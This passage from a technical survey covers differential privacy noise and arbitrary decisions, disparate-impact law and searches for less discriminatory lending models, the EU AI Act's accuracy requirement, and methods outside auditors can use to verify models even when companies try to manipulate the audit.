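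Publishing only the best of the ten models also uses part of the privacy budget. Suppose model A predicts correctly for 801 of 1,000 borrowers, model B predicts correctly for 800, and the lender publishes B if they tie. Removing one borrower for whom only A predicts correctly creates a tie, so the lender publishes B instead of A. One person's data can therefore determine which model the lender publishes, and training A and B privately does not account for this selection step.

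The lender can protect the choice by adding noise to each model's score. One record can change the number of correct predictions by at most 1, so a standard method with a privacy budget of 0.1 per score adds noise of about 10 correct predictions on average. If the budgets are simply added, ten models and ten scores at 0.1 each use a total of 2, even though the lender publishes only one model. Training a random number of candidates, as described in the previous section, can lower this total. If the lender compares the models on public data instead, the scores use none of the budget.

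With 1,000 borrowers, noise of 10 correct predictions is one percentage point of accuracy, about the tolerance of a typical Rashomon set. If the ten models are that close in accuracy, the lender can hardly tell them apart by their noisy scores. The lender would then often do better to use the whole budget for training one model, which needs less noise.

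## Differentially private training and conflicting decisions

Even a lender that uses its whole privacy budget on one model must add random noise during training. Different noise would produce a different model from the same records, and some applicants would receive a different decision. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how often this happens.

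### Why private training must be random

Like the program that lists near-optimal trees, a training procedure without randomness violates differential privacy if changing a single record changes the result. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the procedure can satisfy differential privacy only if it returns the same model for every dataset of that size.

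The effect of the noise is easy to see in logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of features, the score, into a probability. With the usual penalty on large weights, exactly one set of weights is best, so ordinary training gives the same model every time.

The simplest private training method, *output perturbation*, trains the model as usual and then adds random noise to the finished weights. *Objective perturbation* adds a random term to the training objective and finds the best weights for the altered objective. For neural networks, the standard method is *DP-SGD*, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step.

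### Disagreement about one person

Let p be the chance that a training run produces a model that approves a particular applicant. Two independent runs conflict if one approves and the other refuses, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). This is never more than one half, so Kulynych and colleagues double it to get a scale from 0 to 1:

disagreement = 4p(1 − p)

If the probability p that a model accepts the applicant is 0.5, the disagreement is 1, and the applicant is as likely to be refused as accepted. If p = 0.95, only one model in 20 refuses the applicant, but two models conflict 9.5% of the time and the disagreement is 0.19.

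Ambiguity, which depends on whether any model reverses the decision, is of little use here. Gaussian noise can produce any weights, however rarely, so some possible run would reverse almost anyone's decision. The disagreement measure accounts for how likely a reversal is.

### How noise and distance from the boundary interact

For output perturbation, a formula gives the disagreement without any retraining. Suppose ordinary training finds the weights w, and the private version adds noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. An applicant with features x gets approved if the noisy score is above zero, which has the probability

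p = Φ( wᵀx / (σ‖x‖) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below t, and ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector. The noise level σ is inversely proportional to the privacy budget, so halving the budget doubles σ. The table applies the formula to two invented applicants whose feature vectors have length 1.

| Noise σ | Score 0.2 (55% likely to repay): approved, disagreement | Score 0.6 (65% likely to repay): approved, disagreement |
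|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98%, 0.09 | 100%, 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 84%, 0.53 | 99.9%, 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 69%, 0.85 | 93%, 0.25 |

The applicant closer to the decision boundary is affected first, but with enough noise the other applicant's decision becomes uncertain too.

An applicant's predicted probability is a poor guide to disagreement when feature vectors differ in length, because the noise in each weight is multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature. Suppose two applicants both have a score of 1, which is a predicted 73% chance of repaying. If σ is 0.4 and their feature vectors have lengths 1 and 5, their disagreements are 0.02 and 0.85.

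### Retraining thousands of private models

For the other two methods, Kulynych and colleagues measured disagreement by retraining. They trained 5,000 logistic regression models per privacy budget, using objective perturbation, on four small tabular datasets of medical, survey and credit-card data. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, they trained 50 neural networks per budget with DP-SGD. The table compares results at the loosest and strictest budgets. The last column gives the level of disagreement that 5% of test cases reach or exceed.

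| Dataset (training records) | Budget | Performance | Average disagreement | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (622) | 2.5 → 0.5 | AUC 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
| Contraception (1,104) | 2.5 → 0.5 | AUC 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.37 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| Dermatology (268) | 2.5 → 0.5 | AUC 0.83 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| Credit approval (489) | 2.5 → 0.5 | AUC 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
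| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 5.6 → 2.2 | accuracy 71% → 65% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.81 |

One of the mammography records describes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. With a privacy budget of 2.5, the disagreement for this record was about 0.55, so roughly 84% of the models gave the correct answer. With a budget of 0.5, only 58% did.

The credit results are weak evidence about near-optimal models. With a privacy budget of 0.5, the models were barely better than guessing, and their AUC had a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs. Kulynych and colleagues kept the poor models because discarding a model for its accuracy on private data would break the privacy guarantee. The models for the small tables are therefore not a Rashomon set in the strict sense.

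The CIFAR-10 networks come much closer to one, since their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, yet they still disagreed strongly about some photographs. Average disagreement on CIFAR-10 looks low partly because the researchers split the task into ten yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a ship?", and most of these are easy for any given photograph. Networks trained without privacy also differ from seed to seed, so the rise in disagreement as the privacy budget tightens is better evidence that privacy affects disagreement than the level is.

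Accuracy alone would not have revealed the conflicting decisions. When the privacy budget for CIFAR-10 fell from 5.6 to 3.6, accuracy dropped by only 1.5 percentage points, but the 90th percentile of disagreement rose from 0.15 to 0.29. On artificial data with 20,000 test cases, models with the same accuracy disagreed more if their privacy budget was stricter. Disagreement on some cases rose from 0 to 0.8 while accuracy fell by one percentage point. A more accurate private training method would therefore not necessarily make decisions less arbitrary.

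Disagreement can also differ between groups. In the contraception data, it was higher for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. The gap narrowed with stricter privacy budgets because disagreement approached 1 for everyone. Shen, De and colleagues add in *Simple improvements for better measuring private model disparities* that private models' predictions vary so much between runs that it is unclear how to measure differences between groups.

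### How many retrainings an estimate needs

If m models approve an applicant with frequency p̂, an unbiased estimate of the disagreement is 4p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1). Kulynych and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, its error is at most

1/(m − 1) + 4m/(m − 1) × η(1 + η), where η = √( ln(40) / 2m )

For 5,000 models, the limit is 0.08. For the 50 CIFAR-10 networks, it is about 0.95, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is pessimistic, though, because the typical error with 50 models is about 0.11 for a case with a true disagreement of 0.19. That error is still too large to judge an individual case, but averages over thousands of photographs are steadier.

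The auditor can use the same models for many people. To keep the error below 0.08 for 1,000 people simultaneously, the auditor replaces ln(40) with ln(40,000) and needs about 14,000 models, less than three times as many as for one person.

Thousands of training runs are feasible for logistic regression on a small table, but 5,000 runs would take almost 14 years on one machine for a network that takes a day to train.

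Retraining also weakens privacy if outsiders see the results. Under the basic composition rule, privacy budgets add up, so publishing 5,000 models with a budget of 0.5 each gives a total of 2,500. Publishing only the disagreement values can leak information too. With a budget of 0.5, one person's record can move an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to at most about 70%. Such a shift is hard to detect from a single decision but obvious from the approval rate over 5,000 models.

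An institution can keep the retrained models and the results in-house. But if it then withholds predictions with high disagreement, or shows the disagreement to doctors, its behaviour again depends on the private data. Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether an institution can add enough noise to the disagreement estimates to protect the data and still keep them useful.

Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Scraps*, avoid the extra runs by using checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that training already produces. The DP-SGD guarantee covers all of them, so comparing them uses no additional privacy budget. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the model's score from the last checkpoints of one run and from the final models of separate runs. The intervals from separate runs were up to twice as wide for predicting the next word in posts from the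 website Stack Overflow, and up to four times as wide on CIFAR-10.

Checkpoints understate the variation because neighbouring ones share most of their noise. Spacing them further apart helps, and *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) proves for a simple model that suitably spaced checkpoints behave almost like independent runs. An auditor can therefore use checkpoints to show that a prediction is unstable, but a narrow interval does not prove that it is stable.

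### More data, public pretraining and averaging

The four datasets in the retraining experiments are tiny, and more data would reduce the disagreement. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that, for models such as penalised logistic regression, the difference in group fairness between a private model and the ordinary one shrinks in proportion to √d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of records. Both models give the same decision to anyone who is further from the decision boundary than the noise can shift it.

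With ten times as many records, output perturbation needs about a tenth of the noise for the same budget. In the example above, σ would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the disagreement about the applicant with a score of 0.2 would drop from 0.85 to almost zero. But the disagreement about an applicant with a score of 0.02 would be 0.85. More data reduces the number of people affected but doesn't help those at the boundary. The proof does not cover deep neural networks.

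Many institutions use looser budgets than those in the experiments. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) cites deployments with budgets as large as 20. A budget of 20 requires less noise but gives a very weak guarantee, since it allows one record to make a result up to 485 million times as likely.

Pretraining on public data can make private models much more accurate for a given privacy budget. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on private data, including chest X-rays with a privacy budget of 8. Performance differed between groups of patients about as much as it did for non-private models with comparable accuracy. However, these differences are averages over 20 runs, which can hide conflicting predictions about individual patients.

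Averaging several private models can fail to reduce conflicting decisions, because splitting the privacy budget among them adds noise to each. Suppose the budget allows a lender to train one logistic regression with noise of variance σ². If the lender splits the budget among ten models, each needs at least ten times that variance. Averaging their weights divides the variance by ten, so the averaged model is at least as noisy as the single model.

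An institution with several private models can benefit from combining them. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026) compares taking a weighted average of existing models with picking one at random. For the simple task of estimating a mean, it proves that averaging can be at least as accurate as random selection at the same level of privacy when one record has little influence, because independent noise partly cancels. The combined model's guarantee has to account for the privacy loss of every model in the average.

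Averaging can also help when some of the variation does not come from the privacy noise. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) generated synthetic versions of census data with a total privacy budget of 1.5, trained a predictor on each version and averaged the predictions. More versions almost always improved the results, even with a method that had to split the budget among them. Decision trees and other unstable predictors improved the most.

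Averaging checkpoints from one run doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 1, Shejwalkar and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy from 52.8% to 57.5% and cut its reported spread from 2.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Individual predictions may not have become as stable as accuracy, since the networks of Kulynych and colleagues also had a spread of only 0.3 points and still gave conflicting predictions for many photographs.

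### Arbitrary decisions or honest uncertainty

Models may disagree about a case near the decision boundary because the case is hard. Banerjee and colleagues interpret conflict among good models as a possible sign of difficulty, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that such conflict can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If an applicant has a 51% chance of repaying, no model can be sure of the outcome, and a lender that always gives that applicant the same answer hides the uncertainty.

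This argument is weaker when privacy noise creates the disagreement. When the budget changed from 2.5 to 0.5, the added uncertainty about the patient with the malignant tumour came from the institution's choice of budget. The data were the same, and the patient was no harder to diagnose. In the artificial data, even some points far from the boundary had high disagreement, although the ordinary model classified them confidently.

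A private model's confidence may not be a reliable sign of conflicting decisions. Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*, found that DP-SGD can produce overconfident networks. Their modified training method reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy about fivefold on handwritten digits and twofold on images of childhood pneumonia. But as Frohnapfel and colleagues point out, even well-calibrated models can give the same person conflicting predictions.

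Some philosophers see a benefit in arbitrary decisions. Creel and Hellman argue that if every lender used the same model, an applicant refused by one would be refused by all, whereas if lenders used different models, another might accept the applicant. Ganesh and colleagues find this argument more persuasive in hiring, where people apply to many employers, than in medicine or law, where there is often only one decision. Kulynych and colleagues see no benefit in inconsistent diagnoses.

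They also reject a comparison with a fair lottery. A lottery gives equally qualified applicants the same chance each time, but private training draws its noise once and then applies the same fixed model to everyone. An applicant on the wrong side of the decision boundary will be refused on every attempt until the lender retrains the model. The people affected might not be satisfied with an actual lottery either. The survey *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) found that participants strongly disliked randomisation as a response to conflicting models and were more comfortable with a more complex model.

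How much this arbitrariness affects people also depends on who makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research had rarely tested whether differences between models change people's decisions. If a loan officer overrules the model in doubtful cases, a high disagreement score overstates how arbitrary the lender's decisions are, but if the officer follows the model, noise from training determines the outcome in those cases.

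## Searching a lender's alternative models for less discrimination

When equally accurate models treat people differently, the choice between them can put one group at a disadvantage. Under US discrimination law, a lender can be liable for using a model if another would have served its business equally well and harmed a protected group less.

### Disparate impact and the duty to search

A policy has a *disparate impact* if it applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages a legally protected group, such as people of a particular race or sex. To bring a claim, the plaintiff first shows that the policy creates a disparity. The lender can then defend the policy as a business necessity, for instance because its model predicts defaults well. Finally, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a policy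 a *less discriminatory alternative*.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that courts have rarely reached the third step. Little case law therefore covers how to look for an alternative or how much performance a lender must give up for it.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that developers should have to search for fairer models. If many models are equally accurate, some of them will probably have a smaller disparity, though lenders often assume that one model is best and that any fairer model must be less accurate. A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairer ones. Rejected applicants can't search for themselves because they lack the data, money and computing power. Developers already compare candidate models, so they could include disparity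 in the comparison.

Black and colleagues propose that a lender defending its model in court should have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. They also propose that regulators require such searches during development. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote. Companies such as FairPlay already sell these searches, and Black and colleagues present a case study of the online lender Upstart, whose lending model an independent monitor reviewed.

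### US enforcement in late 2026

The two federal laws that matter most for lenders are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing, including mortgages. In 2024, Gillis and colleagues wrote that regulators expected lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main agency enforcing the credit law, has since reversed its position. Its final rule of April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the credit law does not authorise claims of disparate impact.

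The CFPB argues that the credit law bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race but, unlike the employment and housing laws, has no language about the effects of a policy. The old regulation had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which support disparate-impact claims. The agency also fears that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact.

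The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the agency in May 2026. The plaintiffs include firms that help lenders reduce discrimination in their models. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. The court has scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027.

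Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact. NFHA (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general announced in guidance issued in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other areas.

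The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A lender that offers only these products and operates in a state without such a law currently has little legal reason to search for less discriminatory models.

### An audit that finds an alternative or rules one out

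Gillis and colleagues turn the third step of a disparate-impact claim into an optimisation problem. They require an alternative model to refuse no more good borrowers than the lender's model and approve no more defaulters. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because a lender loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, lending is profitable only when the applicant is more than 75% likely to repay.

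The five borrowers from the first section show the difference. Ana, Ben and Dev all repaid. Suppose Ben belongs to a protected group and the other two do not. Model A, which the lender uses, refuses Ben but approves Ana and Dev. It therefore refuses 100% of the good borrowers in Ben's group and 0% of those in the other, a gap of 100 percentage points. Model C refuses only Dev of the three who repaid, which makes its gap 50 points, and it approves no defaulter, so it is a less discriminatory alternative to A. Model B approves all three and has no gap, but it does not qualify because it also approves Chloe, who defaulted and whom A refuses. All three models have the same accuracy.

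For a lender's model f₀, the audit solves

minimise gap(f) subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + s and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + s

FNR is the share of good borrowers the model refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters it approves. The slack s is how much worse the alternative may be on each rate. Like the optimisation methods for decision trees, the search finds an extreme model without listing the others. The auditor can run it without the lender's model, using only that model's two error rates and data on borrowers that include their group. To calculate how much the gap would shrink, the auditor also needs the gap of the lender's model.

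Gillis and colleagues search linear models with a solver that keeps track of the fairest model found so far and a proven lower limit on the gap of any linear model that meets the conditions. Suppose the lender's model has a gap of 10 points. If the solver finds a model with a gap of 6, the auditor has a fairer alternative, even though a better one may exist. If the solver proves that no linear model meeting the conditions has a gap below 9.8, the lender can show that switching to another such model would reduce the gap by at most 0.2 points.

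A failed search through a sample of models doesn't provide such proof. Many fairness methods also replace the error counts with approximations that are easier to optimise. If such a method finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether no alternative exists or the method missed one because of the approximation.

The proof is also limited to the type of model searched, the available features, the borrowers in the audit data and the chosen measure of the gap. Gillis and colleagues warn that a lender could deliberately choose a measure for which no better model exists. They also found that linear models could not match a random forest's error rates on a German credit dataset. They count this as proof that no linear alternative exists, but another random forest might still be fairer.

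### What the audits found

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits. They used the FICO loan data, the German credit data and census data on income, which lenders sometimes predict for customers without a credit history. They compared men and women, except in the FICO data, where they compared people with short and long credit files. For each dataset, they audited a linear model and a random forest, each under normal conditions, after credit tightened and after the repayment rate fell. They trained the lender's model on 60% of the records, searched for an alternative on 20% and tested both on the remaining 20%.

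The search found an alternative model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and in 14 the solver proved within an hour that the gap was the smallest possible. On the test data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18. The table shows the three audits of linear models under normal conditions, with the lender's model before each arrow and the alternative after it. For the income data, a "good borrower" is someone with a high income.

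| Dataset | Gap, audit data | Gap, test data | Good borrowers refused, test data | Others approved, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 → 0.0 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9 → 0.0 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The alternatives did much worse on the conditions that protect the lender's business. The alternative kept both error rates on the test data at or below those of the lender's model in only two of the 18 audits, and those two used the income data. In the German example, the alternative approves 62% of defaulters instead of 34%, so a lender could reasonably refuse to use it. The audit sample for this dataset had only about 200 people, so the solver could find weights that worked for those people but not for others.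 The FICO alternative is more promising because it cuts the gap by almost eight points and raises each error rate by only about one point.

These results support part of the claim by Black and colleagues that a fairer model almost always exists. The search always found one on a fixed set of past borrowers, but there is only weak evidence that such models serve the lender equally well on new applicants. Gillis and colleagues advise against simply adopting the model from the audit and see it instead as a reason for the lender to develop a better one.

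### Deliberate selection and random choice

A duty to search makes sense only if a deliberate search finds much fairer models than a choice based on accuracy alone. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*. They count every way of assigning "approve" or "refuse" to the people in a dataset as a model, even if no training method would produce it, so a dataset of N people has 2^N possible models.

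If an applicant has a probability p of repaying, switching from the best decision to the other one lowers the chance of being right by |2p − 1|. For an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying, refusing is right 55% of the time and approving is right 45% of the time, so switching to approval lowers the chance of being right by 0.10. For an applicant with a 10% chance, the reduction is 0.80. A model can be in the Rashomon set only if the sum of these reductions, divided by N, is at most ε.

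To equalise approval rates, the program approves some refused applicants in the disadvantaged group and refuses some approved applicants in the other, choosing the switches that add the fewest expected errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are women, and many of those refused have a 45% chance of repaying. Approving one of these women raises the chance of a wrong decision from 45% to 55%, which adds 0.10 expected errors. If accuracy may fall by half a percentage point, the program can add 5 expected errors, enough for 50 such switches. Approving 50 more women raises their approval rate by almost 17 percentage points.

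Dai and colleagues found similar effects in real data. On the German credit data and a health dataset, giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy was enough to remove the gap in approval rates. On census income data, it took slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the same sets were much less fair than the fairest ones. Drawing repeatedly and keeping the fairest model can help. On the German data with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of about 40 random models would reduce the gap by 46%. It achieved little on the health data, although it worked better there when the researchers sampled only linear models.

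A lender could expect smaller gains than these because many of the models can't result from ordinary training and the tolerance treats all errors as equally costly. In the example, about 28 of the 50 additional women would default, so the new model would probably fail the conditions set by Gillis and colleagues. The most effective method also uses people's sex or age to decide whose result to switch, and legal scholars disagree about when US law permits this. Random drawing avoids that problem because the developer uses group membership only to compare finished models.

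Selecting for fairness also changes who is affected by the choice of model. On the German data, with a tolerance of 0.4 points, a random model switches the decisions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the fairest model switches them for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues count this as greater arbitrariness for women, but because of how the method works, all of the women affected by the fairest model's switches move from refusal to approval.

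They also prove that in large datasets, the average member of the set is less accurate than the best model by almost the full ε, because slightly worse models far outnumber equally good ones. A lender that draws models at random should therefore set ε no higher than the loss of accuracy it would accept.

### When places are scarce

A bank with a fixed lending budget or a hospital programme with 100 places must turn some qualified people away. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that in such cases near-optimal models produce only a small part of the possible selections. For example, there are over 3.2 million ways to select 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. All are equally useful to the institution, but models tend to pick the same people who look safest on paper.

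The researchers simulated a hospital programme for patients with chronic illnesses, using artificial records modelled on real ones. In one setting, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places and about 320 were qualified. They sampled near-optimal models in four ways and, for each model, selected the 250 patients with the highest scores. Changing the weights of a trained network produced 999 models but only 54 different groups of selected patients, while retraining on random resamples produced 997 models and a different group for each.

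In the original hospital data, the Black patients selected were sicker than the white patients selected, which suggests that Black patients had to meet a higher standard. Jain and colleagues measured this gap as the ratio of chronic illnesses in selected Black patients to those in selected white patients. The fairest selection from each method still had a ratio between 1.12 and 1.19, although equally useful selections with a ratio of 1 or less existed. Any single selection leaves out about 32% of qualified patients, and 15 to 30%, depending on the method, never got a place under any of the hundreds of models.

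This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers find the fairer selections using knowledge of who will turn out to be ill, which a hospital doesn't have when it allocates places. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting better data. None of the four methods searched for fair models, so a targeted search like that of Gillis and colleagues might have done better. The results do show that a large number of models is not enough to give everyone who qualifies a chance of a place.

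### The proposal for the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues base their proposal to report a conflict ratio for each person on their interpretation of "accuracy" in the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining the term. When the European Commission asked for technical standards, it wrote that accuracy means the ability to perform the intended task and is not the same as statistical accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues combine this with the duties to document performance for "specific persons". They conclude that a system used to judge individuals should be reliable for each of them, and that it isn't if equally accurate models contradict each other.

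A company that develops a hiring system can't know who will apply for jobs with its customers. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore want developers to search for models of similar accuracy and give customers a tool that measures how much those models disagree about any new applicant. This would help with human oversight, which the Act also requires.

The proposal would lead to a search like the one Black and colleagues want, but an EU developer would keep its model and use the search to warn customers about doubtful cases, whereas a US lender looks for a fairer model to replace its own. How accuracy should be measured depends on standards that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing. The bodies missed their original 2025 target, and in February 2026 Frohnapfel and colleagues expected the standards to be published in the second half of that year.

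### Applying the method to robustness and privacy

A robustness audit could use the method of Gillis and colleagues but have the solver minimise the share of borrowers for whom an attacker can cause an error by changing one feature. This share would replace the gap between groups as the quantity to minimise, and the limits on the two error rates would stay the same. The effect of an attack is easy to calculate for linear models, so the solver could in principle also prove that no linear model within those limits is more robust than the one it finds.

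Privacy is harder to handle this way. Auditors usually measure leakage by running an attack, and a failed attack, like a failed search, is inconclusive because a better one might succeed. Differential privacy can prove a guarantee about a training procedure, but it doesn't prove which of several finished models leaks least.

The legal argument doesn't extend to robustness and privacy either. Disparate impact law protects groups from discrimination and gives a lender no reason to replace a model that is easy to fool or leaks training data. Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't require developers to look for a safer model among equally accurate ones.

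## What an outside auditor can verify

An outside auditor without training data may only be able to submit inputs and record the answers. A set of different models could usually have given the same answers, however many queries the auditor makes. The company could switch to another model in that set after the audit without contradicting anything it told the auditor.

A model belongs to this set of *consistent models* if it gives the recorded answers, even if it is inaccurate for everyone else, so the set is not a Rashomon set.

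### Narrowing the set with queries

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its result is approximately right for every consistent model. Suppose the auditor measures the gap in approval rates between two groups and accepts an error of at most a. If V(S) contains the models of a known type that give the recorded answers to the queries S, the condition is

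|gap(f) − estimate| ≤ a for every f in V(S)

Once the largest and smallest gaps in V(S) differ by at most 2a, the auditor can meet this condition by reporting the midpoint.

In an invented example, a lender approves everyone whose income reaches a minimum. The auditor knows that the minimum is one of eight amounts and knows the incomes of the men and women who apply.

| Minimum income | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
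|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 96% | 92% | 4 points |
| £25,000 | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| £30,000 | 82% | 68% | 14 points |
| £35,000 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| £40,000 | 60% | 38% | 22 points |
| £45,000 | 46% | 25% | 21 points |
| £50,000 | 32% | 14% | 18 points |
| £55,000 | 20% | 7% | 13 points |

Before the first query, the gap could be from 4 to 22 points. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns £37,000, and the lender refuses. The minimum must be at least £40,000, so the gap is between 13 and 22 points. The auditor then asks about an applicant who earns £47,000, and the lender approves. The minimum must therefore be £40,000 or £45,000, which give gaps of 22 and 21 points.

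The auditor can now report a gap of 21.5 points, with an error of at most half a point, without knowing which of the two minimums the lender uses. The report stays correct if the lender later switches between them, and repeating the two queries will reveal a switch to any other minimum.

Ten well-chosen queries are enough to find the minimum among 1,000 possibilities. Estimating the gap between groups to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 770 randomly chosen applicants from each group. But random sampling works without knowing the type of model.

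For more complicated models, no known method finds the best sequence of queries in reasonable time. Yan and Zhang developed a faster method. It searches for two models that fit the same answers, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, then adds queries to rule out such pairs. The auditor doesn't need the company's training data, but must be able to train many models of the same type.

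### Why flexible models are hard to audit

In the income example, one decision reveals many others, because a lender that refuses someone with £37,000 also refuses everyone who earns less. This isn't true of a model that can produce any combination of decisions. A small random sample can still show how such a model currently treats a group. But to guarantee the group's approval rate to within 25 percentage points after the lender switches models, the auditor must see the decisions for about half of the group, however large it is.

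Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no query strategy beats random sampling for such models. If the auditor has asked about a share q₁ of one group and q₀ of the other, the largest and smallest possible gaps differ by

2 − (q₁ + q₀)

Before any queries, the gap between the groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, a range of 200 points. After the auditor queries the model on 10% of the people in each group, the range is still 180 points, no matter which people the auditor picked.

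Only the split of queries between the groups matters. With 300 women and 700 men, 100 queries about women alone would reduce the range to 167 points. But the auditor would then know nothing about the men and couldn't estimate the current gap.

An auditor who doesn't know the type of model can verify only as much as if the model were completely flexible. For known types, Godinot and colleagues measured the range after random audits of 10% of three datasets, using 500 combinations of model type and settings. On census income data, linear models left a narrow range, while some tree-based models left almost the full 200 points. On COMPAS, where none of the models could fit arbitrary labels well, the differences were smaller. An audit by queries alone can therefore give a useful guarantee for a simple model, but often not for a flexible one.

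Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company with a completely flexible model could still widen the gap. Suppose a lender assesses 500 people from each of two groups and approves 300 in one and 250 in the other, a gap of 10 points. Two kinds of change would widen it, approving the 200 people refused in the favoured group and refusing the 250 approved in the other. If N is the number of such decisions, B the number of queries and s the size of the larger group, the gap can grow by at least

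(N − B)/s = (450 − 400)/500 = 10 points

after 400 queries. With 100 queries, it can grow by 70 points.

These figures assume that the auditor asks about exactly the decisions that matter, which an outsider can't identify in advance. A random sample of 400 people would cover about 180 of the 450 decisions and leave room for 54 points. The auditor usually also wants to estimate the current gap from the sample. If the sample must contain equal numbers from both groups and the estimate must be accurate to within five points, even the best choice of 400 people leaves room for 44 points.

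In tests with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap could not grow as much as the theory allows, because real models are not completely flexible. Larger audits reduced the possible change but did not eliminate it.

### Checking answers against known outcomes

A manipulation-proof audit assumes that the answers come from the model in use during the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study companies that give auditors different answers from those they give customers. As a safeguard, the auditor collects cases whose correct answers are known and accepts only models whose error on them is below a limit. The accepted models resemble a Rashomon set, except that the limit is a fixed error rather than a margin above the best model's error.

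The auditor must keep this dataset private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check gives no protection if the company knows which models the auditor would accept.

The check works best on easy tasks, where an honest model makes few errors and altered answers are easier to detect. In simulations with up to 5,000 queries, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero when the task was to detect smiles in photographs. For another facial attribute and for predicting employment from census data, the auditor could not rule out a hidden gap even with the largest samples.

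Collecting the cases takes the most effort. It is especially hard in lending, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor would need outcomes from other lenders that approved similar people.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) compare decisions across groups without trying to reconstruct the model. Their method can estimate the gap between groups even if the company alters some answers, as long as the chance of an alteration is below one half. It needs more queries as that chance rises. Several possible models remain consistent with the comparisons, which helps the company keep its own model confidential.

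### An audit the provider cannot recognise

Altering very few answers can change the result of an ordinary audit. With 200 people from each of two groups, two altered answers can hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, make this harder by concealing which answers count.

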